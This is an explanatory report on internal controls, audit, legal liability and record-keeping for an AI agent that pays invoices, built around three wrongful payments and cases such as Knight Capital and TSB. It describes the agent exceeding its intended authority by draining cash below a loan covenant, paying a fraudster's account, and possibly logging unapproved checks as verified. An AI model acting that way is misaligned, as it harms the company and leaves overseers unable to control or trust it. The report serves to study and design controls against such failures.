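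| | Amount | Multiple of materiality |
|---|---|---|
| Payments A and B | $93,000 | 0.16 |
| Most the agent could pay in a month | $2,000,000 | 3.3 |
| Most it could pay in a year | $24,000,000 | 40 |

The $2 million is a maximum that assumes all forty payments are wrong, which no auditor would expect. Twelve wrong payments of $50,000 would reach $600,000. The agent makes 480 payments a year, so an error rate of 2.5% would be enough to reach that amount in a year if nobody noticed and corrected the errors.

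The company's monthly reconciliation could change the grade. If it reliably finds wrong payments and someone corrects the books, only the latest month's errors can remain in the year-end accounts. Twelve of that month's forty payments, or 30%, would then have to be wrong. This is unlikely if the agent makes occasional, unrelated mistakes, but much more likely if it pays twice whenever a supplier resends an invoice, because one busy supplier could trigger the fault a dozen times.

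An auditor would therefore want to know why the agent made payment A, not just how much it cost. If the agent had no check for duplicates and nobody reconciled the account properly, the company would probably have a material weakness. If the reconciliation was good, the auditor might classify the deficiency as less severe. One wrong payment doesn't prove that a control is ineffective, since controls only have to provide reasonable assurance.

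A single material weakness is enough for the auditor to give an adverse opinion on the company's controls, even if the accounts are accurate. But the opinion describes the controls at the end of the financial year, so a company whose controls fail early in the year can avoid an adverse opinion by fixing the fault in time for the auditor to test the new control.

### Losing money and misreporting it

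A company can report a loss correctly, and it can publish wrong accounts without losing any money. The North Carolina State Treasurer uses the example of inventory, where counting the stock doesn't prevent theft, but an accurate and timely count stops the company from reporting goods it no longer has. Reconciliation likewise doesn't prevent the theft of cash, but it stops the company from reporting cash that is gone.

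The three payments differ in both respects:

| | Has the company lost money? | How the accounts could be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A: duplicate | Only if the supplier doesn't return it | If the agent records a second purchase, costs are $48,000 too high and the supplier's debt to the company is missing |
| B: fraudster | Yes, unless it recovers the money | If the agent records a payment to the real supplier, the accounts leave out a $45,000 debt and a $45,000 loss |
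| C: early payments | No, it saved $12,000 | The payments may be recorded perfectly, but the $5 million loan may be in the wrong category |

An auditor can accept the accounts after payment B, even though the owners have lost $45,000, as long as the company records the theft and the debt it still owes. The auditor might still report a control failing, because the PCAOB's definition of control over financial reporting includes spending money only as management and directors have authorised. But the failing can count as a material weakness only if it could lead to a material error in the accounts, and a company can waste a lot of money without creating that risk.

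### Why payment C may matter most

Nothing in the records of payment C looks wrong until someone compares the bank balance with the loan agreement.

A balance sheet separates debts due within a year (current debts) from long-term ones. Suppose the $5 million loan isn't due for several years, and the company has reported it as long-term. Under US accounting rules, the company must normally move the loan to current debt if a breach lets the lender demand repayment at the balance sheet date. It can keep the loan as long-term if the lender has given up that right for more than a year, or if the agreement allows time to fix the breach and the company will probably do so. International rules are stricter because the lender must agree to the delay by the end of the financial year.

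The company would owe as much as before, but its accounts would look very different. Suppose it has $9 million of assets that it expects to turn into cash within a year, and $6 million of current debts besides the loan. It then has $1.50 of those assets for every dollar it must soon pay, but only about 82 cents if the loan also counts as current. The auditor would also have to consider whether the company could survive a demand for early repayment.

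Mistakenly reporting the loan as long-term would be an error of more than eight times materiality. The $50,000 cap would not prevent it. A treasurer could help by comparing the cash balance with the minimum the loan requires and telling the accounting staff about any breach. If nobody does this, the company may have a material weakness even though its agent never exceeded a limit.

The auditor's interest in the loan is still limited. A company could break its loan agreement every month and have effective controls over financial reporting, as long as it noticed each breach and classified the loan correctly. The company's managers are responsible for preventing breaches.

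### What COSO asks companies to do

AS 2201 requires the auditor to use the same control framework as management. Most US listed companies use the 2013 framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body set up by five accounting and finance associations. In February 2026, COSO published guidance on applying that framework to generative AI, *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)*.

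The guidance divides AI systems into eight types by what they do instead of by product. The types are extracting data, transforming it, processing transactions, running workflows, making forecasts and judgements, monitoring for problems, summarising information, and working with people through chat. One agent can fall into several types. The agent in the example extracts details from invoices, processes payments, runs a workflow, and judges whether a discount is worth taking.

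COSO says each AI tool should have a named owner with the authority to change it and responsibility for the results. Companies should control prompts and thresholds like other important system settings, with a record of each version, approval for changes and a way to undo them. In the example, someone would have had to approve the sentence about taking discounts "where they save money". A careful reviewer might have asked how much cash the agent could use.

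Under the guidance, companies should also treat AI output as a claim that needs evidence. In one example, an agent that reconciles accounts can record a match by itself only if its confidence is above a tested threshold and no policy exception applies, and it sends everything else to a person. More than one person must approve any change to the threshold, and the company then checks a sample of the results.

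This approach would work better for some payments than others. A confidence threshold could let payment B through, because the agent could be very confident that the fraudster's email came from the supplier. Phoning the supplier provides evidence from outside the agent. For payment A, an ordinary program that compares invoice numbers may be enough, and COSO suggests asking whether simpler software would be more reliable.

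COSO's appendix has a page on agents that carry out workflows with little human input, but most of it is about sending work to the right person rather than making payments. It warns that an agent could route tasks in a way that breaks the separation of duties, and recommends a named steward, simulated tests and approval by several people before anyone changes the routing. Its worked example is an AI system that sent an audit file to a junior employee because of a wrong label.

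That is a much easier problem than an agent sending money to a thief, since someone can take the file back. The appendix's page on processing transactions is more relevant to payments, because it covers matching and recording transactions at high volume. It recommends limits on who can post entries, separation between people who change settings and people who review results, and regular reconciliation by hand. But a wrong payment, unlike a wrong entry in the books, may be impossible to reverse. Companies that let agents release money need stronger preventive controls than COSO's examples describe.

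The guidance is not a binding standard, and it carries a disclaimer that it isn't professional advice. In *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* (2026), the accounting firm Deloitte recommends using the guidance to build on the 2013 framework, not as a detailed rulebook. Deloitte also advises managers to agree early with their auditors on what evidence will be enough. That is sensible because COSO suggests measures, such as how often people override the system, but mostly leaves companies to decide what results are acceptable.

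COSO expects companies to rely increasingly on ranges of acceptable error. If the company accepted one wrong payment in every hundred, 480 payments a year would include about five wrong ones, worth up to $250,000. This is well below materiality, so an auditor might not object. The company's owners might still object to losing that much each year.

### Testing the results instead of the model

In June 2026, Financial Executives International (FEI), an association for senior finance staff, published its own framework, written by controllers and chief accounting officers from large US companies. FEI explains in *AI Is In Your Financial Processes. Are Your Internal Controls Ready?* that accountability used to depend on human review, human approval and a clear trail of evidence. People may be unable to inspect the reasoning behind an AI system's output in the same way.

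The framework recommends testing the results. FEI recommends four methods, which companies can combine: having people review output at important points, running tests with known answers, comparing one AI model with another, and analysing results for unusual patterns. COSO lists the same four and adds independent validation by a third party. *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026), from the accounting firm KPMG, describes such methods as still evolving.

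Tests with known answers work well for duplicates because everyone agrees that the agent should pay each invoice once. They are a poor fit for payment C unless someone has already decided how much cash the agent should leave. Analysing patterns might have helped with payment C, since thirty early payments in one weekend would stand out against forty in a normal month. But the analysis has to run while there is still time to stop the payments.

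### Can one agent both prepare and approve a payment?

Neither AS 2201 nor COSO's guidance prohibits this outright. Like GAO, the PCAOB makes allowances for organisations too small to separate every duty, and lets auditors consider whether other controls serve the same purpose. Deloitte suggests matching the amount of human approval and separation to the risk. The Center for Audit Quality's August 2026 newsletter encourages audit committees to ask where AI may be weakening the separation of duties.

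A company could argue that its managers gave their approval when they wrote the agent's rules, so a second approval for each payment would only slow things down. This argument holds if the rules determine whether a payment should be made. For example, a second approval adds very little for a $500 electricity bill from a supplier the company has paid every month for years.

For riskier payments, an approval is useful only if the approver might notice something the preparer missed. An agent that had already accepted the fraudster's email as genuine would probably have approved payment B too.

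Adding a person doesn't automatically solve this. COSO distinguishes between a manager who approves a match using only the AI's output and one who checks the original documents for at least a sample. The first manager's approval adds almost no information, so the company is still relying on the AI and needs evidence that it works, including records of the prompt, settings and model version.

Separation of duties matters even more for the people who control the agent's settings. An employee who can edit its instructions could add a false supplier, let the agent pay it, and change the instructions back before anyone looked. Raising the cap from $50,000 to $500,000 would increase the agent's possible monthly spending from $2 million to $20 million. COSO recommends that the people who configure an AI system not also approve or review its output.

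A reasonable arrangement would let the agent prepare and release routine payments to established suppliers, while ordinary software blocks duplicates. A person would confirm new bank details by phone, and the treasurer would approve any large batch of early payments. Neither the agent nor the people who review its payments could change the agent's limits. An auditor could test each of these controls without having to interpret the agent's reasoning.

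### When auditors use AI themselves

Auditors also use AI, which could help them here. George Botic, then acting chair of the PCAOB, said in December 2025 that AI can let auditors examine every transaction in some situations instead of a sample. Checking all 480 payments in a year could catch a duplicate that a sample of 25 would probably miss. But Botic also warned that relying too much on AI could weaken auditors' scepticism and judgement, according to CFO Brew's *Acting PCAOB chair defends embattled PCAOB* (2025). *PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports that the current chair, Jim Logothetis, is more optimistic about AI's effect on accounting but also thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job.

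US audit rules contain little that is specific to AI. In 2024 the PCAOB changed its standards to cover auditors' use of software to analyse electronic data, with the aim of making auditors less likely to sign a report without enough evidence, according to the notice in the Federal Register (2024). CalCPA's *AI standard setting regulation in audit part 1* points out that the changes don't specifically address AI, and that no formal safe harbour protects firms that use it. In May 2026 the PCAOB announced a research project on the technology that auditors and the companies they audit use, according to Deloitte's *PCAOB Releases Update on Standard-Setting Priorities* (2026).

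In March 2026 the UK's Financial Reporting Council (FRC) published guidance for audit firms on generative AI and agents, which it described as the first from any audit regulator. The announcement, FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), states that "the human auditor is always accountable", so an audit firm that misses an error can't blame its software. UK accountancy bodies followed in June with a draft statement on the ethical use of AI, according to ACCA's *AI-related risks in audit* (2026).

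FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers the auditors' own tools, not the agents their clients use, but some of the risks are the same. It warns that an agent's understanding of its goal can drift during a long task, because the system may repeatedly shorten the original instructions to save space. It also describes a tool that checks a company's controls one at a time and then adds up the results. Because the tool hasn't been instructed to look for weaknesses the controls share, it may make the controls seem stronger than they are.

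An auditor could easily make that mistake with the payments in the example. A tool that compared each of the 32 payments with the $50,000 cap would pass them all. It would find the loan breach only if someone had set it up to add up the payments and read the loan agreement. If no one had, the audit firm would have to answer for the omission.

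## What must directors and senior managers be able to show?

An auditor can report that a company's controls failed but can't punish anyone for it. Shareholders and regulators can sometimes pursue the people in charge, under standards that differ widely. The law in Delaware, where most large US listed companies are incorporated, requires little more of directors than an honest attempt to oversee the company. British financial regulators expect a named senior manager to have taken reasonable steps to prevent failures, and they can fine a manager who meant well but did the job badly.

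### Delaware's duty of oversight

If the company in the example is a Delaware corporation, its shareholders can't sue the directors directly for the money the agent lost, because that money belonged to the company. They have to bring a derivative suit, which is brought on the company's behalf, and any damages go to the company. They must first ask the board to sue, unless they can show that the board couldn't decide fairly, for example because too many of its members would probably be found liable themselves.

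The duty of oversight is known as the Caremark duty, after a 1996 case about a healthcare company that had paid about $250 million to settle claims that it rewarded doctors for referring patients. According to the law firm Akin, directors may be liable if they fail to set up or monitor systems that keep the company within the law and inform the board of risks. In *Stone v Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court made clear that the duty of oversight is part of the duty of loyalty, so shareholders have to prove bad faith. They can do that by showing either that the board had no reporting system at all or that it had one and consciously ignored what came through it.

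Bad faith is a demanding test because the directors must have known they weren't doing their job. Even gross carelessness is not enough. *Duty of Oversight* (2026) notes that Chancellor William Allen, the judge in *Caremark*, called this "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff.

Suing directors for failing to monitor their company became somewhat easier in 2019, with *Marchand v Barnhill*. Listeria in ice cream made by Blue Bell Creameries had killed three people. A shareholder alleged that the board had no committee for food safety and no regular way of hearing about it, although managers had received reports of contamination. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim go ahead. Blue Bell made only ice cream, so food safety was central to its survival, and the directors had to make some effort to monitor it themselves.

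Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Trial Is Landmark Test for Corporate Liability* (2026) credits that ruling with helping later oversight claims survive a motion to dismiss, but surviving dismissal does not mean winning. A claim against Meta's directors went to trial in July 2025, and the parties settled on the second day. The Blue Bell trial finished in March 2026. Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) called a win for the directors highly probable, even though their testimony about the company's reporting system had surprised the court.

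### Officers have the duty too

Directors of a large company meet a few times a year and may never hear about an AI agent that pays invoices, but the finance chief probably will. In January 2023, a Delaware judge held for the first time that officers, the executives who run a company day to day, owe a duty of oversight like directors do (*In re McDonald's Corporation Stockholder Derivative Litigation*, Delaware Court of Chancery, 2023).

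Shareholders sued David Fairhurst, the head of human resources at McDonald's, for ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment, and alleged that he had committed harassment himself. The judge refused to dismiss the claim. An officer's duty generally covers only that officer's own area. The officer must set up ways to learn about problems there, and either fix them or report them to the board. But an officer with credible information that the company is breaking the law can't ignore it just because it concerns another department.

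This didn't make officers liable for ordinary mistakes, since shareholders must still prove bad faith. It also didn't lead to a judgment against anyone at McDonald's. According to Goodwin (2023), the same judge dismissed the claims against the directors five weeks later. The Delaware Court of Chancery's *Order Granting Dismissal Under Rule 23.1* dismissed the claim against Fairhurst on procedural grounds, because the shareholders had never asked the board to sue.

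Officers are also more exposed than directors to claims of carelessness. Delaware lets a company's charter excuse directors from paying damages for it, and most large companies do this, but a charter can't excuse officers in a derivative suit. A finance chief who connected an agent to the bank account without considering what it might do could face a claim for gross negligence. In Delaware that means something close to recklessness, so one who had run a few tests and set a $50,000 cap would probably be safe.

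### Why a business loss rarely qualifies

Delaware judges distinguish between a company that breaks the law and one that takes a risk and loses money. They do so because they can tell whether a company followed a safety regulation, but have no good way to decide, after a loss, how much risk the directors should have accepted. Directors would also avoid sensible risks if shareholders could sue over every bad outcome.

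The Delaware Court of Chancery applied this distinction in August 2026 when it dismissed a claim against Boeing's directors and officers. The claim followed an accident in January 2024, when a panel blew off a Boeing 737 in flight because workers had removed four bolts and never put them back. The shareholders argued that the board had seen dozens of warnings about manufacturing. The judge found that the board's committees had received regular reports on these problems and on what managers were doing about them, which suggested that the reporting system was working. She also agreed with Boeing that treating every problem as a red flag would make the term meaningless.

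Boeing had done much worse in an earlier case, brought after two crashes in 2018 and 2019. Shareholders alleged that no board committee had been responsible for aircraft safety. The court let their claim proceed, and it settled in 2021 for one of the largest amounts ever in a derivative suit. The two cases differed largely in what the board could show it had asked for and read.

Nelles, Traps and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Delaware Court of Chancery Reinforces Limits on Oversight Liability* that detailed board records are a valuable defence. They represented Boeing and its directors, so they have reason to welcome the ruling, but the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Boeing Decision Appears to Narrow Potential Caremark Liability for Directors and Officers* (2026) also reads it as limiting claims. This standard is open to the criticism that a board can meet it by receiving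 reports, whether or not they lead to safer aircraft.

All three payments in the example look like business risk. Payment A is an ordinary error. Payment B is a crime by an outsider. The Boeing opinion repeats an earlier ruling that how much effort to put into preventing such crimes is a business judgement, unless a statute or regulation requires more. Payment C broke a contract with the lender, which is different from breaking the law.

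Shareholders would have a better claim if the agent made wrong payments again. Suppose the directors learned on Monday that the agent could pay fraudsters and pay invoices twice, but left it running unchanged, and the company lost another $500,000 the following month. Shareholders could then argue that the board knowingly tolerated a breach of the company's legal duty to keep proper accounting controls. They would still have to prove what the directors knew, but the minutes of Monday's meeting might be enough to prove that.

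Bankruptcy could also make a claim easier to bring. In a September 2025 case about the drug company Teligent, reported by Mondaq, the bankrupt company's administrator sued its former directors and officers over failures to comply with drug regulations. Because the company was suing, the administrator didn't need the old board's permission, and most of the claims survived. If the lender in the example demanded its $5 million and the company collapsed, an administrator could sue in the same way. A breached loan agreement would still be a weaker basis for a claim, though, because Teligent's failures concerned compliance with the law.

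### Has anyone sued over AI?

Directors have faced oversight claims over other problems. *How Del. Courts Will Likely Evaluate AI Oversight Claims* (Bongiorno, Perla and Lewis, 2026) reported in May that no Delaware court had yet decided one about AI risk. A month later, Law360's *Operational AI Washing* still found no final decision.

Most shareholder suits so far have been about how companies build AI. The D&O Diary (2026) describes one filed in April against Adobe's chief executive, Shantanu Narayen, and 13 other current and former officers and directors, after several lawsuits accused Adobe of infringing copyright. It also describes a similar suit accusing Microsoft's leaders of causing widespread copyright violations. It makes sense that shareholders began there, because copyright infringement is illegal and an agent's poor choice of which invoices to pay usually isn't.

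### Reasonable steps: the UK's senior managers regime

Banks and other financial firms in the UK have had a stricter system since 2016. Each senior manager has a written statement of responsibilities and must take reasonable steps to ensure that the part of the business they run complies with the regulators' rules. This system would apply to a UK bank that let an agent make payments, but not to the company in the example, which isn't a financial firm.

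The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2023) to Carlos Abarca shows what the duty means when someone else runs the technology. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. Abarca was the chief information officer of TSB, a bank with about 5.2 million customers. TSB was moving its systems from a platform owned by its former parent, Lloyds, to a new one built by SABIS, an IT company owned by TSB's new parent, Sabadell. SABIS relied on other suppliers.

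The move took place over a weekend in April 2018. The data transferred successfully, but online, mobile, telephone and branch banking all had serious failures. The problems affected 1.9 million customers, and TSB took until December to fix them all.

The PRA's case against Abarca was mostly about one letter. On 5 April, SABIS wrote that it was confident the platform would be ready, though some tests weren't finished. Three of its four most important suppliers had sent confirmations, and SABIS expected the last one soon. The PRA considered the confirmations partly statements of good intention, when Abarca needed facts about what the suppliers had done. He didn't ask for an updated letter before the final decision on 18 April, or check whether SABIS had questioned its suppliers' assurances.

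Abarca then gave the board his own assurance. He dealt with SABIS in a single paragraph, which he ended by saying he was satisfied that SABIS's confirmation "can be relied upon". The board's papers didn't include the letter itself. The PRA also criticised him for not ensuring that TSB formally reassessed SABIS after problems with services that had already moved to the new platform.

The PRA did not find that Abarca had acted dishonestly, deliberately or recklessly. He had helped to postpone the move once, when the bank wasn't ready. The PRA still concluded that his conduct was "outside the range of reasonable responses" for someone in his position. It set the fine at £116,600, or 15% of his annual income of about £777,000, and reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early.

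On these findings, a Delaware court would almost certainly have dismissed an oversight claim against him, because he had a reporting system, read its reports and believed them. The PRA objected that he accepted those reports too readily.

Managers who buy AI agents will receive letters like the one from SABIS. A vendor might write that its agent "is designed to detect duplicate invoices" and that it expects no problems with the customer's volume. A manager who wanted to show they had taken reasonable steps would ask how many duplicates the vendor had tested, in what formats, and how many the agent had paid, and would ask again after the vendor changed the underlying model. PRA rules apply to outsourced work even when the supplier belongs to the same group, and the PRA wrote that senior managers "cannot outsource their responsibilities".

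The regime has limits as a model for other companies. It depends on a regulator, which will investigate only serious failures. Abarca's fine came five years after the event, and a fine doesn't compensate the customers. Directors of ordinary English companies owe the company reasonable care and skill, but the company itself usually has to sue them, and boards seldom sue their own members.

### Knight Capital: 45 minutes without a way to stop

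The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) is far more detailed than any published case about an AI agent. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US listed shares. On 1 August 2012, its software sent millions of unintended orders, and the firm lost more than $460 million.

The cause went back nine years. Knight's order router took a customer's order, split it into smaller ones and sent those to the market. An old feature of the router, called Power Peg, relied on a counter to detect when the customer's order was complete. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code in place. In 2005 it moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. After that change, Power Peg would keep sending orders if it ran, even once the customer's order was complete.

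In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was about to start. It was meant to replace the old Power Peg code, and it reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers. Nobody noticed, and Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

The firm had a chance to catch the mistake before the market opened at 9:30 on 1 August. From about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff didn't generally read them.

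Seven servers handled the new orders correctly. The eighth received orders with the reused setting, which activated Power Peg. It turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades in 154 stocks over roughly 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of others that it would have to buy back. Its eventual loss averaged about $10 million for each minute the software ran.

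Staff were watching for much of this time, and senior employees saw a huge position build up in an account with a $2 million limit. The limit wasn't connected to anything that could stop an order. The monitoring screen didn't display the limits, sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight had no procedure for switching off a faulty system, so its technicians tried to repair the router while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

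The SEC faulted Knight under a 2010 rule for brokers with direct access to the market. The rule requires controls that stop duplicate orders, erroneous orders, and orders that would take the firm past a total financial limit set in advance. Knight had checks earlier in the process but no adequate ones at the last point before orders reached the market. When it reviewed its controls, it listed the existing ones and confirmed that they worked, but did not consider what would happen if the router itself failed. After an earlier accident, in which a trading desk used test data in the live market and lost nearly $7.5 million, Knight fixed that problem but did not look for others.

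The rule also requires the chief executive to certify each year that the firm's controls comply. The certificate that Knight's chief executive signed in March 2012 stated only that the firm had "processes" in place to comply. The chief executive hadn't noticed this drafting error and believed the controls met the rule, as did eight senior employees whose own certifications contained a similar error. The SEC found the certificate defective because it certified that processes existed, not that the controls worked. Sarbanes-Oxley certifications by the chief executive and finance chief of a listed company carry a similar risk, because they may rely on certifications from other people who haven't tested the controls either.

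According to NYU SEED's *Knight Capital Americas LLC*, Knight agreed to pay $12 million without admitting or denying the SEC's findings. The SEC charged the firm but no individuals in this case.

Ordinary companies have no equivalent of the market access rule, but the company in the example made the same kind of mistake as Knight. It limited the size of each payment but not the total, and nobody had set up a control to stop payments that would take the account below the $2 million minimum. If the company had capped the agent's total payments at $500,000 a weekend, and payments A and B had gone out first, the agent could have made only ten of the early payments, leaving $2,511,000 in the account.

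Investigators could trace Knight's loss to a particular server and counter. Managers whose AI agent goes wrong may be unable to explain the failure this precisely, and would have to rely on showing that the limits on the agent worked.

### What supervisors expect of firms that use agents

Financial supervisors mostly agree that people remain responsible for what agents do. They have said much less about what evidence would satisfy them.

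The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how UK financial firms treat customers and markets, said in 2025 that it did not plan new rules for AI and would rely on existing ones, including the senior managers regime. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee criticised the UK authorities for their "wait and see" approach. It asked the FCA to publish guidance by the end of 2026, including on how much assurance senior managers should have about AI systems that might harm consumers. The request is reasonable, because a manager can learn from the Abarca case that a supplier's letter isn't enough, but not how many test payments would be enough.

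The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines in November 2025 that expressly cover AI agents. They would make the boards and senior managers of financial firms responsible for overseeing AI risk. Firms would also have to keep an inventory of their AI systems and apply stricter controls to the riskier ones. The inventory would help boards because they can't oversee agents they don't know the company has.

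FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, warned in its December 2025 annual oversight report that agents might act without human approval or go beyond what the user had authorised or intended, and that their many-step reasoning could be hard to trace. It suggested that firms consider limiting what agents can do, tracking their actions and deciding where a person must be involved. These suggestions created no new legal duties.

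US banks have guidance on model risk, the danger of relying on a faulty calculation. The original 2011 version covered models that turn data into estimates, such as the chance that a borrower will default. When regulators revised it in April 2026, they excluded generative AI and AI agents. A bank can still use its methods, such as independent testing, but can't treat compliance with the guidance as proof that an agent is under control.

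### What could the board show about payments A, B and C?

A board needs to show that it knew the agent could move money, put someone in charge of the agent and asked for the right information. It doesn't need to understand how the AI model works. The manager in charge needs evidence that particular controls worked.

| | What the board could show | What the manager could show |
|---|---|---|
| A: duplicate | It received regular figures on wrong payments and asked what caused them | A separate program blocked repeated invoices, and staff had tested it with invoices in different formats |
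| B: fraudster | Its policy on new bank details covered software as well as staff | The agent could not pay a new account until an employee had recorded a phone call |
| C: early payments | It had set a minimum cash balance and received reports on the loan terms | The bank or a separate program would reject payments below that minimum, and someone on duty could switch the agent off |

The company in the example could show very little of this. Its best document is the staff manual that requires a phone call about new bank details. In Delaware, the manual would help the directors, since it is evidence that the company tried to prevent fraud. Under a reasonable-steps standard, it could hurt the manager who connected the agent, because it proves that the company knew about the risk and that nobody applied the precaution to the agent.

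The directors would also be in a much better position if they could show that on Monday they suspended the agent, told the lender, and had someone look for the shared cause of the three failures. Adding a duplicate check and then restarting the agent would repeat Knight's error of fixing only the latest problem.

### Does naming one manager create a scapegoat?

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. A company could easily create one by making a junior accounts manager the "owner" of its payment agent. The manager would have no power to change how the agent operates, because the vendor controls the model, the IT department controls access, and the finance chief wants the discounts.

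The Abarca case partly supports this worry. TSB's board relied on Abarca's one-paragraph assurance without having the supplier's letter in its papers. He also shared responsibility for the outsourcing rules with another senior manager, so it would be unfair to blame him alone for the failed migration.

The PRA fined Abarca for specific things he had the authority to do and hadn't done, such as demanding better evidence from SABIS. The PRA and the FCA also fined the bank, TSB, a combined £48.65 million, according to the Bank of England, which is almost 600 times his fine. Similarly, the SEC faulted Knight as a firm for having no second check, no total limit and no way to stop, even though the technician who missed a server was the obvious scapegoat.

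When everyone is jointly responsible, no one may act on a warning. At Knight, the 97 emails went to a group, and nobody acted on them. A named person at least knows they have to deal with the warning. They also have a reason to object before the agent goes live, since they will have to answer for it later.

The arrangement is fair only if the named manager is senior enough to refuse the agent access to the account, switch it off at a weekend and get test results from the vendor. COSO's guidance also expects the owner of an AI tool to have the authority to change it. The manager also needs to know which of the company's obligations the agent could break. In the example, that suggests naming the finance chief or the treasurer, who would know about the $2 million minimum. An accounts manager who had never seen the loan agreement could have checked all thirty early payments and still approved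 them.

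## Can the records show what the agent did?

Nobody was watching when the agent in the example made its 32 payments, so the company has to work out from records what happened that weekend. *Agent-to-Agent Finance* (Gong, 2026) lists what people need to find out after an agent has paid someone: who authorised the payment, which mandate limited it, whom the agent chose to pay, and whether the payer got what it paid for. No single record covers all of this, and some of the records come from the software that went wrong.

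### Who writes each record?

A company with a fairly complete setup would have five kinds of record after a bad run.

| Record | Who writes it | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank statement | The bank | The amount, date and recipient of each payment | Who approved the payment, and what the agent had read |
| Payment gateway log | The gateway, a system that passes payment orders to the bank | Every order sent through it, including rejected ones | Payments that took another route |
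| Authorisation server log | The server that issues the agent's permissions | Who approved what, and when | What the approver understood |
| Agent log | The software that runs the agent | The emails and invoices the agent opened, and the steps it took | Anything that software failed to write down |
| Written reasoning | The AI model | The model's own account of its steps | What actually led to the payment |

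Many companies will have fewer records. A small firm might connect its agent straight to the bank, with no gateway or authorisation server in between, and would then have only the bank's record to compare with the agent's.

A harness is the software that runs an AI agent. It passes messages between the AI model and the outside world, and it usually writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined sixteen harnesses and similar frameworks. None kept a record that an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it. Thirteen kept nothing comparable, and the other three kept only a log that the software itself added to.

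How independent a record is also depends on who is using it. If the company's IT department runs the gateway, the finance staff who run the agent can't edit its log, which may satisfy the finance chief. A lender that distrusts the whole company would rather see the bank statement.

### Making a claim that records can settle

Suppose the company tells its auditor that a person approved every change of bank details. The auditor couldn't test that statement because it doesn't specify the period, what counts as approval, or where approvals would be recorded.

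Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, propose a way to fix such statements. They adapt it from assurance work, in which an accountant checks a client's statement against agreed criteria and first asks whether the necessary evidence is obtainable. Under their method, a claim about an agent must specify four things before anyone reaches a verdict:

- the policy the agent was supposed to follow, and which version of it
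- the actions and the period the claim covers
- the records needed to settle it, which must be obtainable, and who writes each one
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

Agreeing in advance on the period and the meaning of "approved" stops the company from choosing those that suit it after it sees the results.

An auditor can reach one of three verdicts on a claim that every action followed the policy. The claim is contradicted if the records show that even one action broke the policy. It is supported if the records show that they captured every action and that each one complied, so 480 compliant payments are not enough unless the auditor can rule out a 481st. Otherwise the claim is undecidable, and the auditor has to name the missing record.

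Auditors have long used most of this. Zhao and colleagues add three conditions because agents often write their own logs and record their own approvals.

**An independent record.** A claim about every payment needs a record that would reveal payments missing from the agent's log, held by someone other than the agent and its operators, such as a bank. The auditor compares the two, looking for payments in the bank's record that the log omits and for logged payments the bank has no record of, which may never have happened.

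The record must show that a person approved the details that matter, such as the account number. Suppose a supplier really is changing banks. An employee phones to confirm this and approves "new bank details" without recording the account number. The agent then takes the number from a fraudster's email, so the employee's genuine approval doesn't cover the account the agent uses.

An auditor who has confirmed that nobody changed a log still has to check whether anything is missing from it.

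The approval condition allows one approval to cover a defined batch of payments. Zhao and colleagues think such an approval can still be checked, and that asking people to approve each action may encourage them to trust the machine too readily. An employee could confirm ten suppliers' accounts at once, as long as the approval lists all ten account numbers.

### Did a person approve every change of bank details?

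Zhao and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented firm whose agent emails documents to outsiders. The firm claims that a person approves every external email. An authorisation server holds the approvals, a mail gateway logs the deliveries, and each approval must name the recipient and the exact attachment.

What follows adapts their case to payment B. The bank's payment record takes the place of the mail gateway, and the account number takes the place of the attachment. Suppose also that the company has a supplier register, where employees record their approvals and which the agent can read but not edit. The claim might then look like this:

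- **Policy:** version 3 of the staff manual. Before anyone uses a supplier's new bank details, an employee must check them by phone and approve the account number in the register.
- **Actions and period:** every payment the agent made in June to an account the company had not used for that supplier before.
- **Records:** the bank's payment record, the supplier register and the agent's log.
- **Rule:** a payment complies if the register contains an earlier approval for the same supplier and account number.

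The verdict depends on what the auditor finds. Each row below is a separate version of events.

| What the auditor has | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Only the agent's settings, which let it pay any account | Undecidable, because settings show what the agent could do but not what it did |
| An approval for a different supplier's new account at 10:02, and a payment to that account at 10:15 | That payment complied, but the claim is undecidable until the auditor has checked the rest |
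| Payment B in the bank's record, and a complete register with no approval for the account | Contradicted |
| Payment B in the bank's record, but the company has lost the register's entries for June | Undecidable |
| A signed agent log with 31 payments, and a bank record with 32 | Undecidable for the extra payment until another record shows who sent it |

The third row matches the example, in which nobody approved the fraudster's account. The verdict would be the same if the agent had written "new details verified" in its log, because the policy requires an employee's approval in the register.

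In the fourth row, the auditor can't assume that nobody approved the payment, because the entries the company lost may have included an approval. The auditor should report the loss of those entries as a separate failing. In the fifth row, the agent may have made the extra payment, or an employee may have used the agent's login. The bank might be able to tell which by checking where the order came from.

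A contradicted claim doesn't decide who bears the loss, though an insurer could use the finding to refuse payment.

Even a supported claim would not show what the approver was thinking. Citibank could have proved that three people approved its mistaken transfer, but the approvals alone wouldn't have shown that all three had misunderstood the screen.

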